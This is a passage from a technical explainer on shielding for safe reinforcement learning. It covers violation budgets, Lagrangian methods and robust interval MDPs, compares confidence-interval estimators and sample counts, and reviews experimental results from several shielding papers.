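PPO with the shield stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1 in the four colour-bomb and bridge tasks. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. The difference was much larger in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent could head straight for the goal while the shielded one had to find a way around the lava, but the shielded agent still needed no more than 100,000 steps to learn.

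PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the safety limit but earned much less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits were slowing these methods down, so they ran further tests with a limit of 0.5. CPO then found a near-optimal policy in media streaming and the simpler colour-bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either. In the other colour-bomb task and both bridge tasks, neither method converged within a million steps. These extra results are averages of three runs instead of the usual ten.

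The comparison favours the shield because it is given the safety-relevant transition probabilities in advance, while the other two methods must learn about danger from experience. PPO-Lagrangian also began with a penalty weight of 10 in tasks where the reward for success was often 1, which may have made it too cautious early on. The proof is better evidence of safety than the learning curves, because a media-streaming run has only 625 full-length episodes and a policy exactly at the limit of 0.001 would average less than one violation per run.

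### Budgets compared with Lagrange multipliers

Researchers often state the problem of safe learning as a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. If the first visit to a bad state costs 1 and everything else is free, the expected cost equals the violation probability. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty and maximise

expected reward − w · (violation probability − p)

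where w is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises w when it measures too many violations and lowers it when it measures fewer than the limit allows. It reacts only after the policy has become too dangerous, so it can't guarantee safety during training.

The chain shows that finding the right penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each risky action earns a reward of 1, whether or not the agent survives it. Two careful actions earn nothing at a risk of 0.1, one risky action earns 1 at a risk of 0.19, and two earn an expected 1.9 at a risk of 0.271. If the penalty w is below 11.1, the best policy takes both risky actions, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. If w is above 11.1, the best policy takes neither. At exactly 11.1, all these policies score the same, so the penalty doesn't favor those within the limit. An agent with a violation budget can take the risky action at stage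 1 and repeat it at stage 2 with probability 0.12. This earns an expected 1.11, the most any policy can earn within the limit.

Lagrangian methods need no model of the environment and work with continuous actions. According to *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), these methods give good trade-offs between reward and cost after enough iterations and tuning. Linear programming can solve a constrained MDP with strict guarantees when the whole model is known, including the rewards, but it scales poorly. The budget shield needs only the safety-relevant part of the model and leaves the rewards to the learning algorithm.

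*ProSh* combines a budget with model-free learning. Its budget limits expected future cost, unlike methods that subtract each cost the agent actually incurs. In the paper's example, an agent with a cost limit of 0.5 chooses between a path that has a reward and a cost of 1 and a path that has neither. The best policy takes each path half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5. A method that subtracts actual costs rules out the first path, because its cost of 1 exceeds the budget.

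*ProSh* replaces β with a critic, a learned function that estimates the lowest future cost of each action. If the expected cost of the agent's proposal exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate until the expected cost is within the budget. The bound on expected cost therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, and the agent can exceed the limit if the critic underestimates the danger. The paper's proof that the best safe policy remains available covers only environments without random transitions.

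## How is uncertainty about transition probabilities put into a model?

A violation budget keeps total risk within its limit only if the transition probabilities are correct. An engineer might first estimate each probability by its observed frequency, as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts in Pac-Man. Each of these point estimates is right on average, but the lowest risk computed from them tends to be too low. This is because the computation selects the action with the lowest estimated risk, and that estimate may be low only because the action had few failures by luck.

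Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.1, and the data contain 20 tries of each. An action has no recorded failures with probability 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 0.73. When this happens, the computed V_min is 0 instead of 0.1. A δ-shield would then allow only the actions with no recorded failures, and an agent with a violation budget could take them without using any of the budget.

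Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* that policies computed from point estimates were especially likely to perform worse than predicted. In a betting game where each bet wins with probability 0.2, only the method based on point estimates performed poorly, and it needed almost 10,000 runs to recover.

### Robust and interval MDPs

A robust MDP gives each state and action a set of possible distributions over next states instead of a single one. A policy is safe only if it meets the threshold for every choice of distributions from these sets. In an interval MDP, such as the board game with the uncertain die, the set contains every distribution whose transition probabilities lie within the given bounds.

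Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the interval for one can narrow the interval for another. Lecture slides from PRISM give the example of two next states with bounds of 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.8. The first probability must be at least 0.2 because the second is at most 0.8, and the second must be at least 0.6 because the first is at most 0.4. This narrows the intervals to 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8.

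Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game between the agent and an adversary. At each step, the agent picks an action, the adversary picks one distribution from the set of possible distributions for that action, and the next state is drawn from it. The adversary is used to compute the worst case, so the engineer doesn't have to believe that the environment is hostile.

### What the adversary may choose

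Most methods let the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity, or more precisely (s, a)-rectangularity. Interval MDPs satisfy it because each state-action pair has its own bounds.

Unknown transition probabilities in different states are often linked. Suppose a drone must cross two cells, and in both cells a gust comes from the left with the same unknown probability x, between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise from the right. A gust from the left causes a crash in the first cell, and a gust from the right causes one in the second. The drone survives with probability (1 − x) · x, which is at least 0.21. A rectangular adversary can choose x separately for each cell, so it can use 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, which lowers the survival probability to 0.09. The adversary can also choose the same x for both cells, so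 assuming independence can overstate the worst-case risk but never understate it.

When the agent returns to a state, the adversary may have to repeat its earlier choice (static uncertainty) or may be free to change it (dynamic uncertainty). Under rectangularity, this distinction doesn't affect the probability of ever reaching a set of states, because the adversary gains nothing from changing its choice. It can matter if the specification depends on the number of steps. In an example from the PRISM slides, the probability of reaching a goal in exactly two steps is q(1 − q), where q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest value is 0.24 if q is fixed and 0.16 if the adversary can change it between steps. A finite-horizon shield that assumes dynamic uncertainty can therefore be stricter than necessary if the true probabilities are fixed.

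### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration adds the adversary's choice to the equation for the lowest risk:

V(s) = min over actions a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions for action a in state s. As before, bad states have value 1, and the algorithm repeats the update until the values converge. The only new step is the inner maximisation, which is easy for an interval MDP. The algorithm sorts the next states from most to least dangerous and assigns each its lower-bound probability. It then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper bound until none is left.

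For example, suppose an action has three possible next states. Their lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute.

| Next state | Risk | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Adding 0.1 of the remainder to state A's probability brings it to its upper bound. The other 0.15 goes to state B, and C stays at its lower bound. The action's worst-case risk is then 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.24. The midpoints of the intervals would give 0.18, and assigning the remainder in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.12.

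Sorting m next states takes on the order of m log m operations, compared with m for an ordinary weighted sum, so a round of robust value iteration takes only slightly longer than a normal one. The linear program for ordinary MDPs is harder to adapt. Its natural counterpart for robust MDPs is a nonconvex problem, which is much harder to solve, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues.

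Other sets can fit the data more closely. An L1 set limits the total difference between the true distribution and the estimated one, and a similar sorting step finds the worst distribution in the set. A likelihood set contains the distributions under which the observed counts are not too improbable. According to the PRISM slides, such sets are less conservative than intervals, and a bisection search can approximately solve their inner step.

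The survey reports that evaluating a policy's discounted reward takes polynomial time if the sets are convex (they contain every mixture of their members) and independent between states. It is NP-hard if either condition fails.

The adversary's choices may still be linked between actions in the same state, but then it matters whether the adversary chooses before or after the agent acts. Suppose two exits are dangerous with probabilities x and 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the adversary sees which exit the agent takes before choosing x, it can make the risk 0.9. If it must fix x first, an agent that chooses its exit by tossing a fair coin faces a risk of 0.5. The best policy may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary under (s, a)-rectangularity.

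A short list of complete models, such as one for calm days and one for windy days, is neither convex nor rectangular. The best policy then needs memory, because earlier outcomes are evidence about which model is correct.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the data contain n tries of an action in a state, k of which led to s′. An interval estimator turns these counts into bounds that contain the true probability except with a chance of at most α, the error share of that transition. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

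k/n ± √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

If 10 of 100 tries ended in failure and α = 0.05, the half-width is 0.136, so the failure probability lies between 0 and 0.236.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count. Its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences in n tries would have a chance of α/2, and its lower end is the probability at which k or more would. If k = 0 the lower end is 0, and if k = n the upper end is 1. For 10 failures in 100 tries, the interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. Its advantage over Hoeffding's interval grows for rare events. After 1,000 tries without a failure, the upper bound is 0.0037 with Clopper-Pearson and 0.043 with Hoeffding.

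The better-known Wald interval and uncorrected Wilson interval are unsuitable because they do not guarantee the stated confidence for every true probability, as Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?*, a comparison of estimators for model checking. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction does guarantee it. In their comparison, this corrected interval was preferable for probabilities near 0.5, while Clopper-Pearson gave narrower intervals near 0 and 1, where most risks of interest to a shield lie.

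All of a shield's intervals must be right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of m intervals excludes the true value is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each transition therefore gets α = 0.05/m. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding intervals with this correction to build the interval MDP for their offline shield. Because α appears inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's bound, going from six transitions to six million multiplies the number of samples required per action by only about 3.5.

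The correct calculation divides the error share by the number of transitions, not the width of the interval. The formula printed by Suilen, Parker and colleagues divides the half-width instead, which would make the intervals narrower as the model grows. The PRISM slides, which cite the same work, divide the error share.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also reduce the number of estimates. An action with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one, because the second probability is 1 minus the first and has the same error margin. This shortcut is less useful with three outcomes, since the third probability's error margin is the sum of the other two margins. Together with better intervals and a search for transitions whose probabilities don't affect the result, these reductions cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

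### How many samples the chain needs

In the three-stage chain, the engineer has to estimate the outcome probabilities for the risky actions at stages 1 and 2 and for the unavoidable step at stage 3. Each of these has two outcomes, which makes six transitions. The careful actions each have a single outcome, so the engineer needs no data for them.

Let u be the upper bound on each of the three risks of 0.1. A policy with one risky step faces two hazards, so its worst-case violation probability is 1 − (1 − u)². To keep this within p = 0.2, u can be at most 1 − √0.8, or about 0.1056. If the observed failure rate is exactly 0.1, the half-width must be no more than 0.0056. With 95% confidence and six transitions, α is 0.05/6, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 88,000 samples for each of the three state-action pairs.

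The table shows how this number changes with the estimator, the number of estimates and the safety threshold.

| Estimator | Samples per pair, p = 0.2 | Samples per pair, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, six estimates | 88,000 | 2,400 |
| Hoeffding, three estimates | 77,000 | 2,100 |
| Clopper-Pearson, six estimates | 21,000 | 690 |
| Clopper-Pearson, three estimates | 17,000 | 570 |

Clopper-Pearson needs about a quarter as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality at p = 0.2, largely because Hoeffding allows for the variation of a fair coin, while a count of events with probability 0.1 varies much less. The threshold affects the number of samples even more than the choice of bound. The true violation probability is 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 leaves a margin of only 0.01, and the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin. With two careful steps, the only hazard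 is at stage 3, so u can be as high as 0.2, and about 270 samples are enough even with Hoeffding.

These figures assume that the observed rate equals the true one. About half the time the observed rate will be higher, and the engineer will need more data.

Treating the three risks as unrelated also increases the number of samples needed. If the engineer knew that the same fault caused all three, with the same probability, she would need to estimate only one probability. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 59,000 samples in total instead of 265,000.

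### Checking the intervals more than once

Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals are valid when the number of samples is chosen in advance. An engineer who falls short of 0.1056 might collect more data and recompute the interval until it is narrow enough. Each new check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, so the overall error probability can exceed α. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited checks, the probability that such intervals miss the true value at some point can be 1. According to the paper, this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs in most earlier work that alternates between sampling and solving.

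One remedy is to divide α among the checks. If the checks are evenly spaced, giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i² lets the intervals narrow to a point, but halving the share at each check shrinks it too fast for that to happen.

A better solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample count, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − α. The engineer can therefore check the interval after every sample and stop at any time. In the best sequences, the intervals are only slightly wider than a fixed-sample interval, with an extra term that grows like log log n, where n is the number of samples. Kueffner and colleagues combined confidence sequences with a method that updates the risks while sampling, and needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

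### Linearly updated intervals

Suilen, Parker and colleagues propose a different estimator that can follow an environment whose probabilities change. It starts from a prior interval with lower end l and upper end u, and a strength c, which says how many observations the prior is worth. After n tries with k occurrences, the new ends are

(c · l + k) / (c + n) and (c · u + k) / (c + n)

and the strength grows to c + n. The method keeps a high and a low value for the strength. It uses the high one when the observed rates fit the current intervals and the low one when they don't, so that surprising data move the interval further. An interval can therefore widen again, which helps the method recover from a bad estimate.

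With a prior from almost 0 to almost 1 and a strength of 10, 10 failures in 100 tries give an interval from 0.091 to 0.182. This is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval but has no confidence level. If the environment doesn't change, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. The method gives no guarantee for any finite amount of data, so Meggendorfer and colleagues rule it out.

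Under this formula, the interval becomes too narrow as n grows, because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the random error of an observed rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the true risk is 0.1 and the method processes 10,000 tries in one batch. The interval is then about 0.001 wide, but the observed rate typically differs from the true one by 0.003, so the interval contains the true risk only about 12% of the time.

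*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges that the learned model may not contain the true MDP but describes the intervals as sound in experiments. Its experiments start with a strength of 0, so under the formula above, both ends of the interval equal the point estimate k/n after the first batch.

### Transitions that never appear in the data

All these estimators must be given the set of possible next states. If an action never led to a bad state in n tries, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of that transition is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is positive however large n is. Over an unlimited future, whether the transition is possible matters even if its probability is tiny, because a manoeuvre that a robot repeats forever has a risk of 0 if it cannot fail and 1 if it can.

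One solution is to assume that the transition graph is known. The engineer lists the possible transitions, as for a classical shield, and uses data only to estimate their probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues make this assumption, and so do Suilen, Parker and colleagues. Both keep every lower bound above a small positive number so that no listed transition can have probability zero. That number must not exceed the true probability of the rarest transition, or that transition's interval will exclude its true probability.

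The other solution is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain how to infer the graph from this assumption. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, we can conclude that no other transition exists, and the chance that this is wrong is at most the error share. If an action always leads to the same state and α = 0.05, this takes about 370 tries for p_min = 0.01 and 3,700 for p_min = 0.001.

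An unknown graph also requires more intervals, because any state might follow any other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then allow for as many transitions as the number of states squared times the number of actions. The chain has five states, including the bad state and the safe end, and two actions, so the error budget has to cover 50 possible transitions instead of six. For p = 0.2, Hoeffding's requirement rises from 88,000 to about 122,000 samples per pair, and the careful actions now need samples too.

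No learning algorithm can avoid these assumptions altogether. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* with a pair of environments. In the first, one action leads to a good state with probability x, the other leads to a bad state with probability x, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second swaps the two actions' effects. An agent that must never reach the bad state is certain to succeed if it always chooses the right action and certain to fail if it always chooses the wrong one.

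Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, the data look the same in both environments and it can only guess. To find a nearly optimal policy with an error probability of at most α, it therefore needs at least

N ≥ ln(2α) / ln(1 − x)

samples. With α = 0.05, this is about 2,300 for x = 0.001 and 2.3 million for x = 0.000001. Since x is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

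Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every temporal-logic formula that no fixed number of steps can decide, including "never enter a bad state". Alur and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that some temporal-logic specifications have this problem. They also cite algorithms that have guarantees because they assume a minimum probability or a known graph.

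These theorems rule out a guarantee that a learner will find a nearly optimal policy. A shield can still be safe if it treats every transition it cannot exclude as possible. But over an unlimited horizon, the worst-case risk of the robot's repeated manoeuvre would then be 1 regardless of the data, so the shield would have to block it.

The risk is easier to bound over a finite horizon. If the manoeuvre succeeded in all of 10,000 tries, its failure probability is at most 0.00037 with 95% confidence. The risk of at least one failure is then at most 3.6% over 100 repetitions, but the bound rises to 97.5% over 10,000.

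## What does a shield built on uncertain probabilities guarantee?

Robust value iteration computes a worst-case risk for each action, which a shield can use in place of the exact risk. As with exact risks, a violation budget then limits the total risk of a run, while a θ-shield limits only the risk of each action. If the probability intervals come from data, both guarantees also require the intervals to contain the true probabilities.

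### What "safe with high confidence" means

Suppose an engineer builds a shield with a safety threshold of p = 0.1 and a confidence level of 95%. The threshold concerns chance during a run, such as a gust of wind hitting the drone, while the confidence level concerns chance in the data. If the engineer repeated the procedure many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the datasets would give intervals that contain the true probabilities. In their survey of robust MDPs, Suilen and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

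If the intervals are right, every policy that a sound shield accepts has a violation probability of at most 0.1. This includes policies trained on the same data, because the intervals are right for all transitions at once. If the intervals miss the truth, the theorem promises nothing, and the violation probability could be 1. The overall probability of a violation is therefore at most

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

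If a shield limits the probability of a safety violation to a threshold p whenever its intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the overall bound is p + α(1 − p), where α is the chance that they don't. With a strict threshold, α contributes far more to this bound than p does. For example, p = 0.001 with 95% confidence gives an overall bound of 0.051, about fifty times the threshold.

Raising the confidence level requires a fairly modest increase in samples. In the three-stage chain, going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires by about 1.8. With p = 0.1, this lowers the overall bound from 0.145 to 0.101.

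The figure of 0.145 is an average over datasets, but an engineer usually has only one dataset. If 1,000 robots use the same shield, at most 100 of them violate the specification on average when the shield's intervals are right, but all 1,000 might violate it when the intervals are wrong.

When a true probability falls slightly outside its interval, the harm is often small. In the chain, an upper bound of 0.1056 on each hazard is just low enough to allow one risky action at p = 0.2. If the true hazards are 0.11, the real violation probability is 0.208. But the theorem does not limit how far the true probabilities can fall outside their intervals, or how much risk this adds.

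The confidence level also applies to the procedure, not to each shield it produces. Suppose the unavoidable hazard in the chain is 0.25, so no policy can meet p = 0.2. With correct intervals, the procedure would find that no shield is possible. It produces a shield only when the estimated upper bound is 0.2 or less, so every shield it produces is unsafe. This happens with at most 5% of datasets, but an engineer who keeps drawing new datasets until one yields a shield will eventually get an unsafe one.

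### Budgets against the worst case

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the violation budget to robust MDPs. The agent still chooses a distribution d over actions and a budget b(a, s′) for each action and next state, but the shield now requires the worst-case expected next budget to be at most the current budget b:

Σ d(a) · max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · b(a, s′) ≤ b

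The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. The minimum budgets β must also hold in the worst case, and β at the start must be at most p. If even the safest policy has a worst-case risk above p, no such β exists and no shield can be built.

By the soundness theorem, every policy the shield accepts has a violation probability of at most p, whichever distributions the adversary picks. If the sets are correct, the true distribution is one of the adversary's options, so the expected next budget is also at most b under the true probabilities. The proof for known probabilities therefore still applies, and the agent still always has an acceptable next choice.

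The true probabilities are usually more favorable than the worst case, so the budget shrinks on average and the agent can never use the difference. The chain shows how much this restricts the agent. Suppose p = 0.2 and the agent is careful at stage 1. The table gives the highest probability with which it may then take the risky action at stage 2. The values are for an observed failure rate of exactly 0.1 for each of the three hazards and Hoeffding intervals with an overall confidence of 95%.

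| Samples per hazard | Upper bound on each hazard | Highest probability of "risky" at stage 2 | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.255 | No shield possible | – |
| 1,000 | 0.149 | 0.40 | 0.136 |
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.83 | 0.174 |
| 77,000 | 0.106 | 1 | 0.19 |

With 100 samples, the unavoidable hazard alone could exceed the threshold. With 1,000 samples, the agent can act, but it must avoid most of the extra risk it could safely take.

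### How much reward the shield can cost

With an exact β, the shield accepts every policy that meets the threshold in the worst case. But some policies that meet it in the true environment fail it in the worst case, and these may have the highest reward. A second theorem bounds the resulting loss of reward. Its proof modifies any policy that is safe in the true environment until the shield accepts it.

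The agent follows the policy for T steps, then switches to a very safe policy whose worst-case violation probability from the start is p − κ. With a discount factor γ, the switch reduces the reward by at most γ^T times the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

The modified policy may still exceed the threshold in the worst case, by up to Tη + Δ. Here η measures how far the learned sets stray from the true distributions: it is the largest difference in the probability that the two can give to any event in one step. Δ is the largest difference between a state's lowest risk in the true model and its worst-case lowest risk in the learned one. To bring the average back to p, the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each run and follows the very safe policy throughout with probability

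(Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)

The last source of loss is an imprecise β, which reduces reward in the same way as when the probabilities are known. The theorem adds up the three losses and uses whichever T gives the smallest total.

The bound shows that the loss disappears as the data grow and β becomes exact, but it is too loose to predict the loss. For example, if β is exact, Δ = 0, γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05 and no distribution is off by more than η = 0.0001, the best choice of T is about 240, and the bound still allows a loss of 41% of the reward range. For undiscounted rewards, the theorem replaces T with a limit on the expected time until a run either fails or becomes permanently safe. The general formula for that limit grows exponentially with the number of states.

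Both theorems allow the shield to use a smaller safety-relevant model if it merges only states that are equivalent for safety. Merged states must have the same labels and available actions, and each action must have the same set of possible distributions over the merged states. These conditions are enough for soundness, but the bound on lost reward also requires each history in the smaller model to correspond to a single history in the full one.

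The second version of media streaming, one of the paper's test environments, doesn't meet this last condition. Its shield tracks a danger level and the time but not how full the data buffer is, which reduces 44,440 states to 2,222. The buffer fills and empties at random, so the history of danger levels doesn't determine how full it is. The safety guarantee still holds there, but the bound on lost reward doesn't apply.

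### Tests with learned intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield on three environments in two versions each.

| Environment | States in the shield's model | Limit p |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited use of the fast option | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, avoid bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, get treatment after a bomb | 4,950 | 0.01 |
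| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | 4,624 | 0.5 |

In the second colour-bomb task, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. In slippery Pac-Man, each move has a 10% chance of being replaced by a different move chosen at random.

A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. At 20,000 samples per pair, even the smallest model, with 225 states and five actions, needs 22.5 million samples. The comparison covered one shield that used the exact probabilities, one that used point estimates, and two that used intervals. One interval shield was given the set of possible transitions, and the other was given only the smallest probability that any transition could have.

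With few samples, neither interval shield could always be built. In slippery Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet even the lenient limit of 0.5 in the worst case. The shield that wasn't given the possible transitions also needed a minimum number of samples to identify them.

In the tests, the interval shields stayed within the limit whenever they could be built. They earned less reward than the exact shield when data were scarce, but came close to its reward as the number of samples increased. The point-estimate shield could always be built and often earned a high reward, but it frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples.

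The measured violation rates are weak evidence because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. In ordinary Pac-Man, an agent with a violation probability of 0.1, twice the limit, would complete 15 episodes without a violation about 21% of the time. An agent exactly at the limit would have at least one violation about 54% of the time, giving a measured rate of at least 6.7%, above the 5% limit. In the second colour-bomb task, an agent at twice the limit would have a 40% chance of no violations in all 45 episodes. The case for the interval shields' safety therefore rests on the theorem, and the experiments are more informative about how much data the shields need.

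### Shields from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no simulator, and the only data are records of how an existing controller behaved. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy from these records alone. Galesloot and colleagues build a θ-shield for this setting. They compute an interval MDP from the dataset and allow an action if its worst-case risk is below θ.

One approach combines the shield with safe policy improvement, which looks for a policy that is likely to perform at least about as well as the existing controller, called the baseline. It focuses on safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), an algorithm that changes the baseline's behaviour only for state-action pairs that occur often enough in the data and copies the baseline everywhere else. In the experiments, a pair had to occur more than three times in three benchmarks and more than seven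 times in the fourth.

Copying the baseline is dangerous if the baseline takes bad risks. The shield therefore removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. If the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the first, the other two get 0.55 and 0.45. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline, so its performance guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, not the original controller.

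The safety theorem covers each allowed action separately. With probability at least 1 − α over the data, after any allowed action in the true environment, the agent can still satisfy the specification with probability at least 1 − θ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's later actions will achieve this probability, and it doesn't bound the total risk of a run.

Frozen Lake, one of the four benchmarks, shows the difference. The specification requires an agent to cross a slippery 8 × 8 grid and reach the goal without falling into a hole in the ice. With small datasets, the shielded methods learned policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. These policies used only actions the shield allowed, but they still failed the specification it was computed for.

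The other benchmarks were randomly generated MDPs with traps, a boat drifting near a waterfall, and a Pac-Man maze. For each dataset size, Galesloot and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times with 90% confidence, drawing a new dataset each time. They reported the average reward over all runs and over the ten worst, which shows how bad the results can be with an unlucky dataset. When data were scarce, the shielded methods generally did better on both measures, with larger gains in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

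The evaluation measured safety only through reward. Unsafe states had negative rewards and all others had rewards of zero or more, so a negative total showed that a policy sometimes reached an unsafe state. A positive total doesn't show that the risk was below θ, because positive rewards can outweigh the negative rewards from occasional visits to unsafe states.

The implementation's intervals also differ from those the theorem relies on. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency, but the implementation centres its intervals on an estimate that combines the observed counts with a prior. Suppose the prior counts as four observations of each of four possible next states, and one of these states then occurs in all 16 real tries. The estimate for that state is 20/32 = 0.625, although its observed frequency is 1. Intervals from so few tries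 are wide and may still contain the true probability, but the inequality no longer guarantees this at the stated confidence.

More data sometimes made the shielded baseline perform worse. Galesloot and colleagues picked values of θ that worked well for small datasets and kept them for large ones. As the intervals narrowed, the worst-case risks fell, so more actions met the limit θ. The wide intervals had added an unintended safety margin. A designer who relies on wide intervals for caution would have to tighten θ as the data accumulate.

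### Permissive policies with intervals

A permissive policy fixes a set of allowed actions for each state in advance, so it limits total risk without giving the agent a risk budget to manage. Huynh and colleagues compute such policies for interval MDPs. Every memoryless deterministic policy that stays within the allowed sets meets the risk threshold for all probabilities in the intervals. Policies that randomise or use memory also meet it if they stay within these sets, because a memoryless deterministic policy can already attain the highest risk.

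In one example, a robot must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can take a fast action that reaches the goal with probability 0.78, or a medium action that is safer but has to succeed twice. All probabilities are uncertain by the same amount. With an uncertainty of ±0.05, the permissive policy allows both actions. With ±0.1, it allows only the fast one, whose worst case is 0.68. As the uncertainty grows, the policy blocks the nominally safer medium action first because the error affects it twice.

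To find the largest allowed sets, the solver must check each action against every distribution in its interval set. The worst case always lies at a corner of the set, so one method writes a constraint for each corner. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. A second method uses linear-programming duality to express the worst case, and its number of constraints grows only linearly. For a model of aircraft collision avoidance with 640 states, the second method cut the constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000 and the time from 145 seconds to 4.3. In models where each action has few next states, listing the corners was faster.

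Across the benchmarks, the permissive policies kept between 67% and 99.98% of the available actions in states that offered a choice, while a single policy kept between 24% and 50%. These percentages weight all states equally, so they don't show how much freedom the agent has in the states it visits.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* avoids searching for the largest sets. Its algorithm starts with all actions allowed and computes the highest risk any allowed policy could have under the worst probabilities. It removes actions whose risk reaches p, then restarts the computation with the remaining ones. If no action in a state has a risk below p, it keeps the safest one and marks the state as unverified.

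The resulting set omits some safe policies, although the paper describes it as the maximal set of safe policies. In the chain with p = 0.2, the algorithm allows the risky action at stage 2 and therefore removes it at stage 1. This excludes the equally safe policy that takes the risk at stage 1 instead. In the coin-flip example with p = 0.5, the algorithm blocks the fatal action on both sides because the threshold applies in every state, however unlikely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this kind of shield sound but overly conservative.

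A satellite simulation shows how severe the conservatism can become. The satellite had to keep enough battery power and avoid spinning its reaction wheels too fast. The shield used a model with 51,450 states, learned from 125,000 data points for each operating mode. For the requirement "remain safe for the next two steps", the paper reports guarantees for 59.6% of the states. For "remain safe for all time", the algorithm found no safe action in any state. Although the two-step guarantee covers only two minutes at a time, all 1,000 simulated satellites under that shield survived ten orbits while choosing actions at random. Without the shield, all of them failed.

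### Adding up the worst step risks

*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) presents an early way to limit total risk under uncertain probabilities. Each action has a risk equal to the worst-case probability that it leads directly to a bad state. The agent starts with a risk allowance of p, and the risk of each action it takes is subtracted from it. The method blocks every action after which some possible path would exceed the allowance, then finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among those that remain.

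In the chain with known probabilities and p = 0.2, this method gives the right answer for agents that don't randomise. The risks from one risky action and the final hazard add up to 0.2, which is exactly the allowance, while a second risky action would bring the total to 0.3. At p = 0.195, the method blocks every risky action, even though taking one gives a violation probability of only 0.19. A violation budget would still permit one, because it accounts for the agent facing the second hazard only if it survives the first.

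The allowance also does not account for how likely each path is. In one example from the paper, an action has a 0.05 chance of immediate failure and a 0.5 chance of leading to a state where the next step fails with probability 0.1. The true risk is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, but the method adds 0.05 and 0.1 to get 0.15. In another example, two steps with a worst-case risk of 0.3 each count as 0.6 instead of 0.51, so the method rejects a policy that meets the limit of 0.55. If a path can repeat a risky step forever, the total is infinite. Dimitrova and colleagues remove some of these cases by treating any state from which failure is certain as a bad state.

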